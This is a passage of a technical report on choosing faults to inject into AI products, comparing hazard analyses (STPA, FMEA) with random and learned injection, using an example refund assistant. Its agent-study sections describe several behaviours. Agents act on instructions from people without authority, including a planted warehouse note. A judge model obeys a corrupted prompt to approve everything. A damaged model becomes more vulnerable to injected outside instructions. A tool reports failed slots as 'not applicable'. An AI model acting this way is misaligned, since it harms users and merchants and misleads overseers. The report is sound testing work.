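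The headline result is that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many critical faults as the strongest baseline. That factor matches the sum of the two hazard rates for the full method, divided by the same sum for the best baseline, which flipped bits in the 20 top-ranked weights at a random time:

(42.25 + 76) / (3 + 1) = 29.56

Replacing only the bits and keeping the random time gives

(31 + 68) / (3 + 1) = 24.75

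Adding STPA timing then multiplies the result by 118.25 / 99, or about 1.19, so most of the headline factor of 29.56 comes from the search inside the network. The factor is also sensitive to small changes in the baseline, because the baseline produced so few hazards. Two more baseline hazards per 100 runs would have lowered it to below 20.

Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the work on a newer version of openpilot with a redesigned network. The full method made the car get too close in 35% of runs and leave its lane in 50%. They didn't test the searched bits at random times, so this result supports the search but doesn't show whether STPA timing helped.

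A team that rents its planner can copy the triggers but not the search. STAFI suggests that good triggers help only if the fault is harmful enough. This fits the RAVEN II study, where many corrupted values lay within the normal range and had no effect.

### Letting software choose the faults

Some tools learn which faults are dangerous instead of relying on hazard analysis. DriveFI, built by Jha and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a graph in which probabilities link variables such as speed, distance and throttle. The network predicts what a fault would do, so the tool can discard most faults without simulating them.

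DriveFI measures safety as

δ = *d*<sub>safe</sub> − *d*<sub>stop</sub>

where *d*<sub>safe</sub> is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*<sub>stop</sub> is how far it travels before it can stop. The car is safe while δ is above zero. A fault counts as critical if δ is positive without the fault and the network predicts that it would be zero or less with the fault.

DriveFI picked 561 of the 98,400 faults in under four hours. In simulation, 460 of those 561 (82%) caused a hazard. By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused none.

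Some of DriveFI's large advantage probably comes from using harsher faults. The random runs don't seem to have drawn from the same list of faults. The 460 hazardous faults make up about 0.47% of that list, so 5,000 random draws from it should have hit about 23 of them. The random campaign also included bit flips in the graphics processors. Fewer than 2% of the single-bit flips led to wrong driving commands, and the driving system recovered from all of those. DriveFI's chosen faults directly set outputs such as the throttle to extreme values.

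The reported speed-up of 3,690 times compares 615 days of simulation with four hours spent selecting faults. At the same nine minutes per run, simulating the 561 selected faults would take another three and a half days. DriveFI also had to be trained on random injections first, with 20 to 50 runs for each fault, so random injection was part of the guided method.

There is less evidence for reinforcement learning. Moradi and Denil's *Machine-learning assisted model-implemented fault injection* describes a program that learned to inject faults into a cruise control. It needed fewer simulations than random injection to find the first critical fault, and a larger share of its faults were critical. Moradi and Denil call this a "limited validation". They also planned to use a Bayesian network, but they had no data set to train it on and would have had to generate one by simulation.

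*Machine Learning-based Fault Injection for Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Oakes, Moradi and colleagues) uses the same kind of learner in a simulation-aided hazard analysis. The engineer chooses the injection point and fault type, in the paper's example a speed sensor that sticks at one value, and the learner chooses the value and when to inject the fault. The learner earns a higher reward for more speed, a smaller gap and an earlier crash.

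The program found faults that caused a severe collision on a dry road, in rain, and in rain at night. One complete pass took about 20 minutes on a powerful computer. Oakes and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that their approach is better, but they didn't run random injections for comparison. They also warn that a poor model or reward function can cause the program to miss a hazard, and that the worst fault it finds may not be the worst there is.

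Their division of labour would suit a team that already has an STPA or FMEA. The analysis supplies the injection point and fault type, and the search finds the exact value, which an entry such as "incorrect process model" leaves open. The refund team could try this with wrong purchase dates or refund amounts. Defining a useful reward would be harder. If the reward is the amount of money wrongly paid, most runs would score zero, and the search would have little information for choosing what to try next.

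Relying on human knowledge can rule out some faults entirely. *ISimDL* (2023) contrasts two kinds of tool for testing neural networks. Some use human knowledge to shorten the list of faults, so that a random draw is more likely to hit an important one. ISimDL keeps the whole list and gives important faults a higher chance of selection, so every fault can still be selected. A hazard analysis lacks this advantage because it shortens the list.

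### Working back from a good outcome

Testers can also use data lineage to choose targets, mainly in ordinary software built from microservices. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) describes a method that starts with a successful run. A tool traces which services and messages contributed to the outcome and turns the trace into a logical formula. A solver then finds sets of faults that could have prevented the outcome. The tester injects one of these sets and uses the result in the next round.

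The method looks for redundancy. Suppose the refund assistant correctly refuses to refund a 45-day-old order. At first, the trace shows only that the planner read the current policy and refused, so the tool suggests giving it an outdated policy passage. In the next run, the planner drafts a refund, but the checker rejects it. The refusal now has two possible supports:

Refusal = planner refuses ∨ checker rejects

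A tester has to defeat both to prevent the refusal, for example by combining the outdated passage with a flipped verdict. The refund team found the same pair earlier through the control column of its FMEA worksheet. The lineage tool would find the pair from two runs, without anyone listing the checker as a control.

According to the 2019 paper, the method can expose "deep" bugs involving several injection points and fault types that a random strategy may not reach. The method suits lost or delayed messages better than subtly wrong text, because a trace shows which message the planner used but not which false sentence would change its decision. A language model may also take different steps when the tester repeats the run, so the fault set may no longer match those steps.

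The methods differ mainly in what a team has to have before it can start.

| Method | What it chooses | What it needs that hazard analysis doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Fault and moment | A model of how the system moves, fault-free recordings, and training data from random injections |
| Reinforcement learning | Value and moment | A fast simulator, a reward function and many trial runs |
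| Search inside a neural network | Bits to flip | Access to the weights and gradients, and recorded inputs |
| Data lineage | Sets of injection points | Detailed traces and runs that repeat reliably |

STPA and FMEA take hours of work from people who know the product, but that work can begin before the product runs. The other methods also require someone to define a hazard, which is the first step of STPA. DriveFI needs a safety distance, the learning program needs a reward, and the lineage tool needs a definition of a good outcome.

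### No comparison yet for language-model products

No published study appears to have compared guided and random injection on a product built around a language model. Researchers have injected many faults into such products, but they have mostly chosen the faults in other ways.

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses only random injection. In each faulty run, the researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight. The campaign covered 218 tasks and 6,814 runs, including fault-free ones. The faults resemble those in STAFI, so a natural next experiment would be to add a search for dangerous bits or a trigger based on what the agent is doing.

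*AgentCheck* (2026) instead uses a fixed grid. It puts every agent through the same 12 types of fault in tool replies and scores the agent out of 10 on each. Across five agent configurations, the average scores were 8.6 to 10 for faults in running the tool but only 4.2 to 5.2 for faults in the quality of the data. The type of fault therefore makes a large difference for agents that call tools, which is encouraging for guided injection because a hazard analysis can direct a team towards wrong data. But a team could get much of the same benefit from a simple rule, such as injecting more wrong data and fewer timeouts.

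Other studies, including those by Zhou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, choose faults to cover a range of types. The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues can already restrict a fault to a particular phase or agent, so researchers could use it to compare faults injected at chosen moments with faults injected at random ones.

The nearest evidence comes from EAST, whose tests of simulated robot arms violated safety requirements about as often as random tests did. The random tests also drew on EAST's short, sensible list of operators, so they were fairly well targeted. The refund assistant's team could likewise find little difference if it compares its ranked list with random draws from a carefully chosen set of faults.

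### A comparison the refund team could run

The refund team could settle the question for its own product with three campaigns:

- The random campaign draws its injection points, fault types and moments from the 270 combinations.
- The mixed campaign takes its injection points and fault types from the ranked list but injects them at random moments.
- The guided campaign uses the ranked list with the triggers from the analysis.

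Comparing the first two shows whether the analysis led to better fault locations and types, and comparing the last two shows the same for injection times. The openpilot studies addressed only timing.

All three campaigns should use the same customer requests, orders and fault duration. They should also draw wrong policy passages and order records from the same stock. Otherwise, the guided campaign could cause more hazards just because somebody wrote more convincing false text for it. The team should count hazards per planned run and per activated fault, then group them by cause so that one weakness isn't counted 50 times.

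The team needs about 200 runs in each campaign to have an 80% chance of telling a hazard rate of 10% from one of 20%. At a minute per run, all three campaigns would take ten hours. Telling 23% from 29% takes more than 800 runs per campaign. The hours spent on the analysis belong in the comparison too, since the team could have spent that time and money on more random runs.

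## How well the analyses anticipate what injection finds

A guided campaign can cause more hazards than a random one even if its list of targets omits half of the product's flaws. To find out how complete the list is, the team has to compare the failures it finds through injection with the entries it wrote beforehand.

### Two measures

The anticipation rate is the share of failures found by injection that the analysis had already listed. The confirmation rate is the share of listed entries that injection reproduced, counting only entries the team tested with an activated fault.

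Suppose the refund team's list has 32 entries. The team tests 20 of them, and 12 lead to the predicted hazard, so the confirmation rate is 60%. Injections chosen without the list then reveal ten different failures, seven of which are on it. The anticipation rate is therefore 70%, but with only ten failures the true rate could be from about 35% to 93%.

A sound analysis can have a low confirmation rate. STPA assumes that safeguards don't work, so an entry can describe a real hazard that never reproduces because the checker stops it every time. The hazard may also be too rare to show up in 20 runs. A low anticipation rate is more worrying, because it means the product fails in ways that nobody had thought of.

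Both rates depend on what counts as a match. A worksheet row such as "the planner gives a wrong answer" would match almost every failure but wouldn't help anyone choose a test. The team can use the rule it applies when merging its STPA and FMEA lists, which requires a match to have the same injection point, fault type and hazard. Somebody who didn't write the list should do the matching, and the team should freeze the list before the first run. As in the comparison of campaigns, the team should count causes instead of runs.

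The definition of a failure matters too. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flip bits in the instructions of a graphics processor while it runs a small language model. They count any token that differs from the fault-free output as silent corruption. That rule is sensible for studying processors, but in the refund assistant it would count a reworded apology and a wrong refund equally as failures.

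### Why some injections must ignore the analysis

If every injection comes from the list the analyses produced, nearly every failure found will trace back to an entry on it, so the anticipation rate will be close to 100% no matter how much the list leaves out.

A listed fault can still have an effect that nobody listed. In the RAVEN II study, for example, the injections revealed that the safety processor received no feedback from the motors or brakes. But a campaign guided by the analysis doesn't inject faults at points the analysis overlooked, so it can't reveal failures that start there.

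Part of the campaign therefore has to come from a source other than the analyses. The refund team could use the random campaign it already needs to compare guided and random injection. If one random run in 20 reveals a new failure, 200 runs will reveal about ten.

Random draws are less independent of the analysis than they look. The team draws them from its own list of injection points and fault types, so the random campaign also misses any connection missing from that list. Incident reports and customer complaints aren't limited by the list, but they seldom include silent failures. Using both sources can reveal some failures that either one alone would miss.

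### Estimating what nobody listed

A team can also estimate how much its analyses have missed before it injects anything. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works when two teams analyse the same product separately.

Suppose team A lists 24 failure modes, team B lists 20, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 24, or half. If it found half of all the failure modes there are, its 20 entries imply a total of 40:

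*N* = (24 × 20) / 12 = 40

Together the teams have listed 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different failure modes, which leaves about eight of an estimated 40 still missing. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard approximation puts the total between 32, the number already listed, and about 48.

The calculation assumes that team B is equally likely to find a failure mode whether or not team A found it. In practice, the teams usually notice the same obvious failure modes and often overlook the same others. If the product has 60 failure modes and neither team would ever think of 20 of them, the estimate is still 40, because it covers only the failure modes that the teams could find. The 32 entries are then 53% of the total, rather than the estimated 80%.

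Shared blind spots always push the estimate down, so the team should treat it as a minimum. Careless matching pushes the estimate up. If the teams describe two of the 12 shared failure modes so differently that nobody matches the descriptions, the overlap falls to 10 and the estimate rises to 48.

Teams with different backgrounds will share fewer blind spots. The shop could ask its engineers for one list and its customer service staff for the other. The text-to-image study has 47 entries from each method, but the same person made both lists, so they wouldn't support such an estimate.

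### Comparisons of the methods on other systems

The only controlled experiment here is Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), which divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different technique for each. The techniques were STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Each group wrote one list of software safety requirements per system.

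| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of requirement types found | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced about 36% more requirements, so it also produced more requirements per minute. The difference in requirements was statistically significant, but the averages come from only nine lists, three for each technique.

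Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row recall, which suggests the share of all real requirements that a technique found. But they had no independent list of real requirements and divided by the total that the three techniques produced. The three averages add up to exactly 100%. If two techniques had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once, the sum would be higher. So either the lists had nothing in common, which is hard to believe for a train door, or the total counted duplicates separately. Either way, the figures show which technique produced the longest list, but not which list was the most complete.

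The second row is more useful for choosing faults because it counts different types of problem, such as missing input and missing feedback. The gap between STPA and FMEA is small in that row.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a 2014 case study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, the aviation guideline, on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA found hazards that the guideline's process left out, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. That process includes FMEA, but the comparison focused on its other parts. Leveson developed STPA, so the result isn't independent.

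This evidence applies best to the parts of an AI product that resemble a train door controller. The refund call is one of them, because it is a command with conditions that an engineer can write down, and STPA's questions suit it well. The experiment gives no reason to expect that either method would reveal a mistake that the planner and checker share because of their training. Its participants were students with little experience of safety analysis who had two hours for each task, and nobody checked their lists against actual failures.

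### FMEA checked against hospital incidents

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the FMEAs of two teams at large English teaching hospitals with the hospitals' incident database. Each team had analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) made the same comparison for a radiotherapy service that treats lung cancer, where a team of seven carried out an FMEA covering 36 failure modes.

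| | Antibiotics | Lung radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the incident reports | 3 years | 2 years |
| Incidents compared | 22 | 38 |
| Incidents of a listed type | 13 (59%) | 25 (66%) |
| Largest group of unlisted incidents | Omitted doses (7) | Delays (6) |

These are anticipation rates for reported incidents rather than injected faults, and they probably overstate how well the method predicts failures. The antibiotic teams met in 2009, but the incidents they failed to list had already happened in their own hospitals between January 2006 and January 2009, so the teams weren't predicting anything. The radiotherapy team was also analysing an established service, and its facilitator drew up the first list partly from old risk assessments.

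Broad entries helped as well. Gilmore and Rowbottom give the example of an undeliverable treatment plan, a single failure mode with several possible causes. A tester would need a separate entry for each cause.

The omitted doses are a real example of a shared blind spot. Neither antibiotic team listed them, although they were the most frequently reported failure, and a capture-recapture estimate from the two teams' lists could not have accounted for them. Adding omitted doses would have brought the list's coverage to 20 of the 22 incidents, or 91%.

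Omitted doses should also have been easy to find, because "no" is the most basic HAZOP guide word and STPA involves checking what happens if each command is not given. Similarly, nine of the 13 radiotherapy misses were delays or problems with appointment times, which the guide word "late" covers. This suggests that the hospital teams needed better prompts more than greater imagination, although neither study tested that.

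The teams' scores matched the incident reports no better than their lists of failures did. Shebl and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two sets of ratings. The teams mostly rated severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, while every matching incident had caused minor harm or none. Teams rate the worst outcome they can imagine, whereas people reporting incidents rate what they saw happen. The one failure that the teams expected every three or four days was "rare" according to the incident database. The teams may have been right, since incident reporting is patchy, but the disagreement is another reason to leave occurrence out when ranking failures for injection. In the radiotherapy study, team members' scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale for half of the 34 failure modes they first rated.

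Another radiotherapy clinic let staff report incidents by choosing from the failure modes in its FMEA. Over more than 15 months, the reports helped the analysts identify 16 failure modes they had missed, according to *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*.

The percentages don't carry over to AI products, because people carry out most steps in a hospital process and can report what went wrong, while a refund assistant can repeat the same unnoticed mistake hundreds of times before anyone complains. The tendency to miss omissions and delays is more likely to carry over, because a team that deals with them every day may stop seeing them as failures. Omissions and delays are also among the easiest faults to inject.

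### Injection results on agents

None of the five agent studies below checked an earlier STPA or FMEA of a language-model product against what injection later found. They took their faults from other sources, so they provide no anticipation rate. The closest result is a confirmation rate for hardware from the data-centre study by Kulkarni and colleagues, where faults followed the predicted path in all four physical tests.

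The table gives an interpretation of whether a competent team would have listed what these studies found. The answers are not findings from the studies, and they benefit from hindsight.

| What injection found | Would an FMEA worksheet list it? | Would an STPA list it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent accepts a message with required content missing | Yes | Yes |
| A second route for the same evidence prevents many failures | Probably not | Yes, because the diagram shows the routes |
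| A checker with a bad prompt approves wrong answers | Yes | Yes |
| A stronger model makes that checker worse | No | No |
| An action happens twice after its confirmation is lost | Yes | Yes |
| With repeats blocked, nobody can tell whether the action happened | Only if the duplicate check has its own row | Yes |
| An agent obeys somebody with no authority over the task | Probably not | Yes, if the team asks who may command the agent |
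| A damaged model produces malformed tool calls | Yes | Yes |
| A damaged model works normally but is easier to attack | No | No |

### Messages between agents

In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, 80.2% of the activated faults ended in a failed task. The faults were messages that went missing, arrived late, or carried partial, wrong or out-of-date content. A team with a list of guide words would write all of these down in a few minutes.

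It is harder to foresee how much harm each fault does. When agents did tasks on a shopping site, corrupted content caused 99.6% of runs to fail, and missing content caused 53.0% to fail. When they repaired software, corrupted content caused 3.1% to fail, and missing content caused 100% to fail. The difference depended on how each task used and checked the evidence. A worksheet would list both faults for both tasks, but the team could easily rate them equally severe.

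The arrangement of the agents also mattered. In two of the three arrangements, a worker's evidence had only one route to the agent that made the final decision, and about 3% of the faulted runs succeeded. The third arrangement added a direct route, and 53.0% succeeded. Switching to it rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%. An analyst could have predicted the direction of this result by counting the arrows into the final decision on a control diagram. The gain was partly due to the test's design, because the copy on the direct route was sent before the interceptor could change it.

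A lost message did less harm when the agent had another chance to get the information. In one group of 110 runs on a site administrator's tasks, the tester dropped a tool's reply partway through each run. The agent later received another table of data in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. In FMEA terms, the control "the planner tries again" worked well when it could operate.

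### Stronger models and closed loops

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 fault types from the research literature into three multi-agent systems. MetaGPT writes code, Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and Camel shops on a simulated website. They ran each system with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3, both since superseded. They measured how many tasks a system could still solve with a fault injected, counting only tasks it solved without one.

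Table-Critic includes a judge that checks another agent's answers, much as the refund checker reads the planner's drafts. One injected fault altered the judge's prompt so that it would trust that agent unconditionally, then added errors to the agent's reasoning. The system still solved 70.61% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3, but only 6.32% with GPT-5, the stronger model. GPT-5 followed the corrupted prompt, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the answers anyway.

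The refund team's worksheet already has a row for a checker that approves everything, with a changed prompt as the cause. But a better model could make this failure worse, and nothing in the worksheet would lead the team to expect that. Most people would expect a better model to help, as it does with other faults. MetaGPT, for example, kept 45.34% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 23.29% with DeepSeek-V3 when a fault put invented facts into its messages. The permissive-checker test is therefore worth repeating after a model upgrade, even one that improves everything else.

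MetaGPT passes work down a line of agents, and with faulty plans it completed as little as 43.84% of its tasks. Table-Critic sends bad work back for correction and still completed more than 89%. A control diagram would show this difference, since only Table-Critic has a feedback loop around its plans. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the systems do different jobs, and writing code from a bad plan may be harder than answering a question about a table.

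Zhou and colleagues found that repeated, circular and misdirected messages barely affected MetaGPT, which kept over 93% of its tasks because its message system filters out such messages. Missing or incomplete messages did much more damage. A worksheet with a single row for "communication fault" would hide that difference.

### Lost confirmations

The lost refund confirmation is on both of the refund team's lists, and two studies suggest that it belongs there. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) replayed recorded model responses through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. The trials included crashes just after an action and requests that arrived twice. The action took effect more than once in 117 of 200 trials with each of three simpler versions, and in none with the full version, which gives every action a fixed identity that the receiving system checks.

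A separate set of trials dropped or delayed the confirmation, as in the refund example. The simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials and the full version in none. All the repeats were new alerts or ticket updates. Changes to a case's status never repeated, because the receiving system checked the old status first. Whether a lost confirmation is dangerous therefore depends on the tool, and FMEA's control column should record details like this.

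A version that blocked repeats but didn't check afterwards what had happened gave the more surprising result. No action took effect twice, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. For the refund assistant, a duplicate check prevents a double payment but doesn't show the planner whether the customer has received the money. An FMEA team might stop after noting that the tool rejects duplicate calls. An STPA team is more likely to go on, because STPA involves identifying what information the planner needs and where it comes from.

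The full version had its own failure mode. It didn't mark an action complete without saving a record of it, so when faults prevented the save, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. It also ran at about a seventh of the simplest version's speed. Xu's paper is a preprint without peer review, and the receiving system was a small test database, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested how 16 models decide whether to retry an action, a decision no model had to make in Xu's trials. The models did everyday tasks in simulated apps. In one condition, an action returned an error that didn't show whether the action had gone through. Agents mishandled up to 49.7% of these runs, either by repeating an action that had worked or by not repeating one that had failed. Of the mishandled runs, the action took effect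 twice in 41.3%, and the app refused the repeat in about half.

The fault affected the strongest models much less. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.6% of the tasks without the fault and 96.2% with it, and GPT-6 Astra's pass rate did not drop. A refund team using one of these models might find that its duplicate check rarely catches a duplicate.

### Instructions from the wrong person

The same two models did badly on another of Lia and Dipta's hazards, a message in which someone other than the user, such as a friend or colleague, asked for a change that only the user could authorise. On average, the models failed 42.2% of the tasks they otherwise passed when this hazard was present, compared with 21.8% for the unclear error. Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate fell to 45.6% and GPT-6 Astra's to 66.7%.

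In the refund assistant, an order record might contain this note from the warehouse: "Customer upset, please refund everything." The note is genuine and the lookup tool returns it correctly, so an FMEA team checking for broken parts would find nothing wrong. A control diagram would have no command arrow from the warehouse to the planner. An STPA team would find this case if it asked what happens when the planner treats ordinary information as a command.

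Lia and Dipta also combined their hazards, usually four at a time. In the combined runs, 18.9% of failures appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. They describe this as an upper bound, and some of it may be chance, since an agent can behave differently each time. It still supports the objection that a worksheet which considers one failure at a time will miss some combinations. However, the four hazards together reduced the average pass rate by 38.2 percentage points, less than the 67.3-point total of their separate reductions, probably because they often broke the same tasks.

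### Corrupted weights

Few product teams would think of a memory error that changes two bits in a model's weights, but they may still have listed its effects. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, some damaged models produced malformed tool calls, and others repeated a single token until they reached their output limit. An FMEA worksheet can include both failure modes without naming the cause. Agents never recovered from the repeated tokens, but they completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of the runs with malformed calls, depending on the model. Other faults led to valid actions with wrong numbers, which the guide words "more" and "less" cover.

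One fault made the agent easier to attack without reducing its success on ordinary tasks, a result that would have been much harder to list in advance. The researchers took a fault that had let an attack succeed and repeated it across a set of security tests, in which outside text tries to give the agent new instructions. Successful attacks rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, while success on ordinary tasks went from 56.0% to 58.0%. Across randomly chosen faults, the average attack success rate hardly changed, so such faults are probably unusual. But a team that checked only whether the agent still did its job would have missed this one. A shop that rents its planner can't inspect the supplier's memory for errors, but it can repeat its own attack tests periodically, along with its refund tests.

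## Drafting the analysis with software and revising it after each campaign

Before the first campaign, the refund team's list of faults is partly guesswork. The results show which entries were wrong, and later changes to the product can make correct entries wrong. Keeping the list up to date takes skilled people's time, so several research groups have had language models draft parts of such lists.

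### Revising the list after a campaign

Suppose the refund team's first campaign gives these invented results.

| Entry | Result | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy text | In 20 activated runs, the planner drafted 17 wrong refunds. The checker stopped 11, and the shop paid six. | Detection falls from 8 to 6, and the entry gains a second effect |
| Refund confirmation lost | In 20 activated runs, the planner repeated the call 14 times. The refund tool rejected every repeat. | Detection falls from 7 to 2 |
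| Refund amount changes after the checker's verdict | No wrong payment in 20 runs, but only two activated the fault | The ratings stay the same, and the tester repairs the test |
| Not on the list | A confirmation arrived ten minutes late, and by the next morning the shop had paid twice | The diagram gains a controller, and the list gains several entries |

The team bases each new detection rating on the 95% upper confidence bound for the miss rate, giving one point for every 10%, rounded up. The checker missed six of 17 bad drafts, so its true miss rate could be as high as 58%, which gives a 6. The duplicate check missed none of 14, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 19%, which gives a 2.

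The outdated policy's score for choosing tests (severity times detection) falls from 56 to 42, but fixing the fault becomes more urgent because the team now knows it leads to wrong refunds. The worksheet had listed a single wrong refund as the only effect. The logs show that the planner also sometimes saved the 60-day limit to memory, where it could affect later decisions even after somebody deletes the old page.

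The changed refund amount did no harm, but the fault didn't activate in every run because the interceptor searched for "30.00" and the product usually sends amounts in cents, as "3000". Even if the fault had activated in all 20 runs, the team would need to find out why it did no harm before changing the entry. The team could justify a lower detection rating if a control had stopped the fault, but if the injected value made no difference, the result would only be a reason to try another value.

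The late confirmation came from the random campaign. The conversation ended normally with one refund, so the oracle marked the run as safe. Overnight, a scheduled job in the shop's finance system resent the refund, as it does whenever a confirmation takes more than five minutes. Nobody who drew the control structure knew about this job.

It is better to draw the job as a controller than to add only "confirmation arrives late" to the worksheet, which would leave the job out of the diagram. The team can then go through the four kinds of unsafe control action for the job's resend command and find, for example, that the job might resend a large refund that the refund tool had rejected for lack of approval (H2). The oracle also has to check the payment record again after the job has run. If the diagram had already included the job, the team would have looked for a missing failure mode instead,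 perhaps by applying the guide word "late" to the confirmation.

Organisations with similar products can share the failure modes they discover. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a prototype that collects failure modes from several FMEA studies in one database and lets staff submit new ones.

### When the product changes

Changing the product can invalidate entries in the analysis that nobody has edited. Hong and colleagues treat a model upgrade or a new prompt as a control action by the data scientists, so the usual STPA questions apply to it. In one of their loss scenarios, the data scientists trust a new model version without checking how it works with the product's other software.

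The refund team can find the entries to reopen by starting at the changed component and following the arrows in the diagram. It should also reopen any entry that relies on that component as a control.

| Change | Entries to reopen | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model for the planner | Every entry that depends on a decision by the planner | Fault-free runs, then the most severe of these entries, including those that passed before |
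| New prompt for the checker | "Checker approves everything" and every entry with the checker as its control | Known bad drafts sent to the checker, and outdated policy text |
| New version of the refund tool | Entries about its messages and its duplicate check | Lost confirmations, duplicate calls and refunds without approval |
| New refund window in the policy pages | Every entry that depends on the window | Outdated policy text, with new test orders |

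Sometimes the team has to change a test before rerunning it. If the shop extends its refund window from 30 to 50 days, a refund on the 45-day-old test order becomes correct, but the old oracle would still report a hazard. The outdated page is now the one with the 30-day limit, so it could make the planner refuse a refund that the shop owes (H3). The team therefore has to rewrite both the effect and the oracle.

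The team could rerun a fixed set of ten entries every week to catch model updates that the supplier doesn't announce. At 20 one-minute runs per entry, this takes under three and a half hours. *Active STPA* (Silva Castilho, 2019) uses data from operations, such as flight monitoring and voluntary reports, to detect when a system is drifting towards higher risk. The refund team could log how often the retriever returns an expired page and reopen the entry if this becomes more frequent.

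### What language models can draft

Software can help with this upkeep even without a language model. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* stores each loss, hazard, unsafe control action and loss scenario as a linked object in Python. If the refund team did the same, a script could follow the links and list the entries that a change affects.

The framework also uses GPT-4o, now an old model, to write unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. Twenty control actions can lead to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. In a trial on an aircraft's wheel brakes, people familiar with STPA rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful.

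The figure for loss scenarios is too high. The prompt also contained hazards from other systems, including a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. The raters accepted all 22, including a satellite communication error that stops the collection of scientific data, which is plausible for a satellite but irrelevant to testing an aircraft's brakes. Excluding these 22 leaves 27 accepted scenarios out of 50, or 54%. The braking example also came from the STPA handbook, which may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

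In a separate test on 75 pairs of hazards and losses, the model found every link that the handbook lists. It also proposed extra links, at least one of which seems to have been left out of the handbook by mistake, since radiation that reaches someone who isn't a patient can clearly injure that person.

Hong and colleagues use a language model for more of the work, starting with the list of stakeholders. Their example is a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They used GPT-4o to help list 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and then to help merge the hazards into 50. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost under $2. They then designed controls for three of the hazards and examined one control action in detail.

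Only they judged the results. They found some hazards they wouldn't have thought of, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions, but described others as minor or far-fetched. One of the 50 hazards is the lack of a central dashboard. This is a missing control rather than a hazardous state, so a tester has nothing to check for at the end of a run.

### False data in medical devices

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) automates the part of the analysis closest to fault injection. The paper's tool looks for ways an attacker could feed false data to a learned model in a medical device. It follows STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, and treats every component that supplies data to the model as a possible entry point. An analyst provides the control structure. The tool then finds the technologies named in the device's documents, searches a public database for their known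 vulnerabilities, and asks a language model which ones could let false data in. For those, it describes an attack in five stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

In one scenario, software detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. An attacker exploits a flaw in an image viewer, alters the exposure settings and causes a wrong diagnosis. A tester could imitate the fault without repeating the break-in by changing the exposure on its way to the model. Hallajiyan and colleagues didn't run any of the attacks, so their results measure how plausible the scenarios are.

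In a test on five devices cleared by the American regulator, the tool found all 30 technologies named in the documents and selected 57 of 165 vulnerabilities as relevant. A manual check confirmed 36 of the 57 (63.2%). The check found no mistakes in a random sample of 22 of the 108 rejected vulnerabilities, but there could still be about a dozen among all 108.

The researchers had the tool write scenarios only for the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities. A scenario counted as correct only if two other language models both accepted every step. The reported accuracy of 95.3% is the average of the five devices' percentages. Across all devices, 32 of the 36 scenarios (89%) were correct. Without the manual check, only 32 of the tool's 57 selections (56%) would have been relevant and led to a correct scenario.

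The tool took about three minutes on the eye-disease software, compared with an estimated 5.5 hours by hand. It could save time even if someone checked all of its output, and a team could rerun it whenever new vulnerabilities appear. Hallajiyan and colleagues still recommend a final human review.

### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

Drafting tools can fail too, so *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to one. The hazards it identifies include a tampered product description that steers the analysis and instructions that change unnoticed between runs. The tool therefore records the model, settings and inputs of each run. These records would also help the refund team tell whether a new entry comes from a change in the product or in the drafting model.

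Ordinary code in the tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and kind of unsafe control action. The language model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. But when one model's replies broke off in eight slots, the tool marked those slots "not applicable". Although the log records the failures, someone reading only the finished analysis could mistake them for judgements that no hazard exists.

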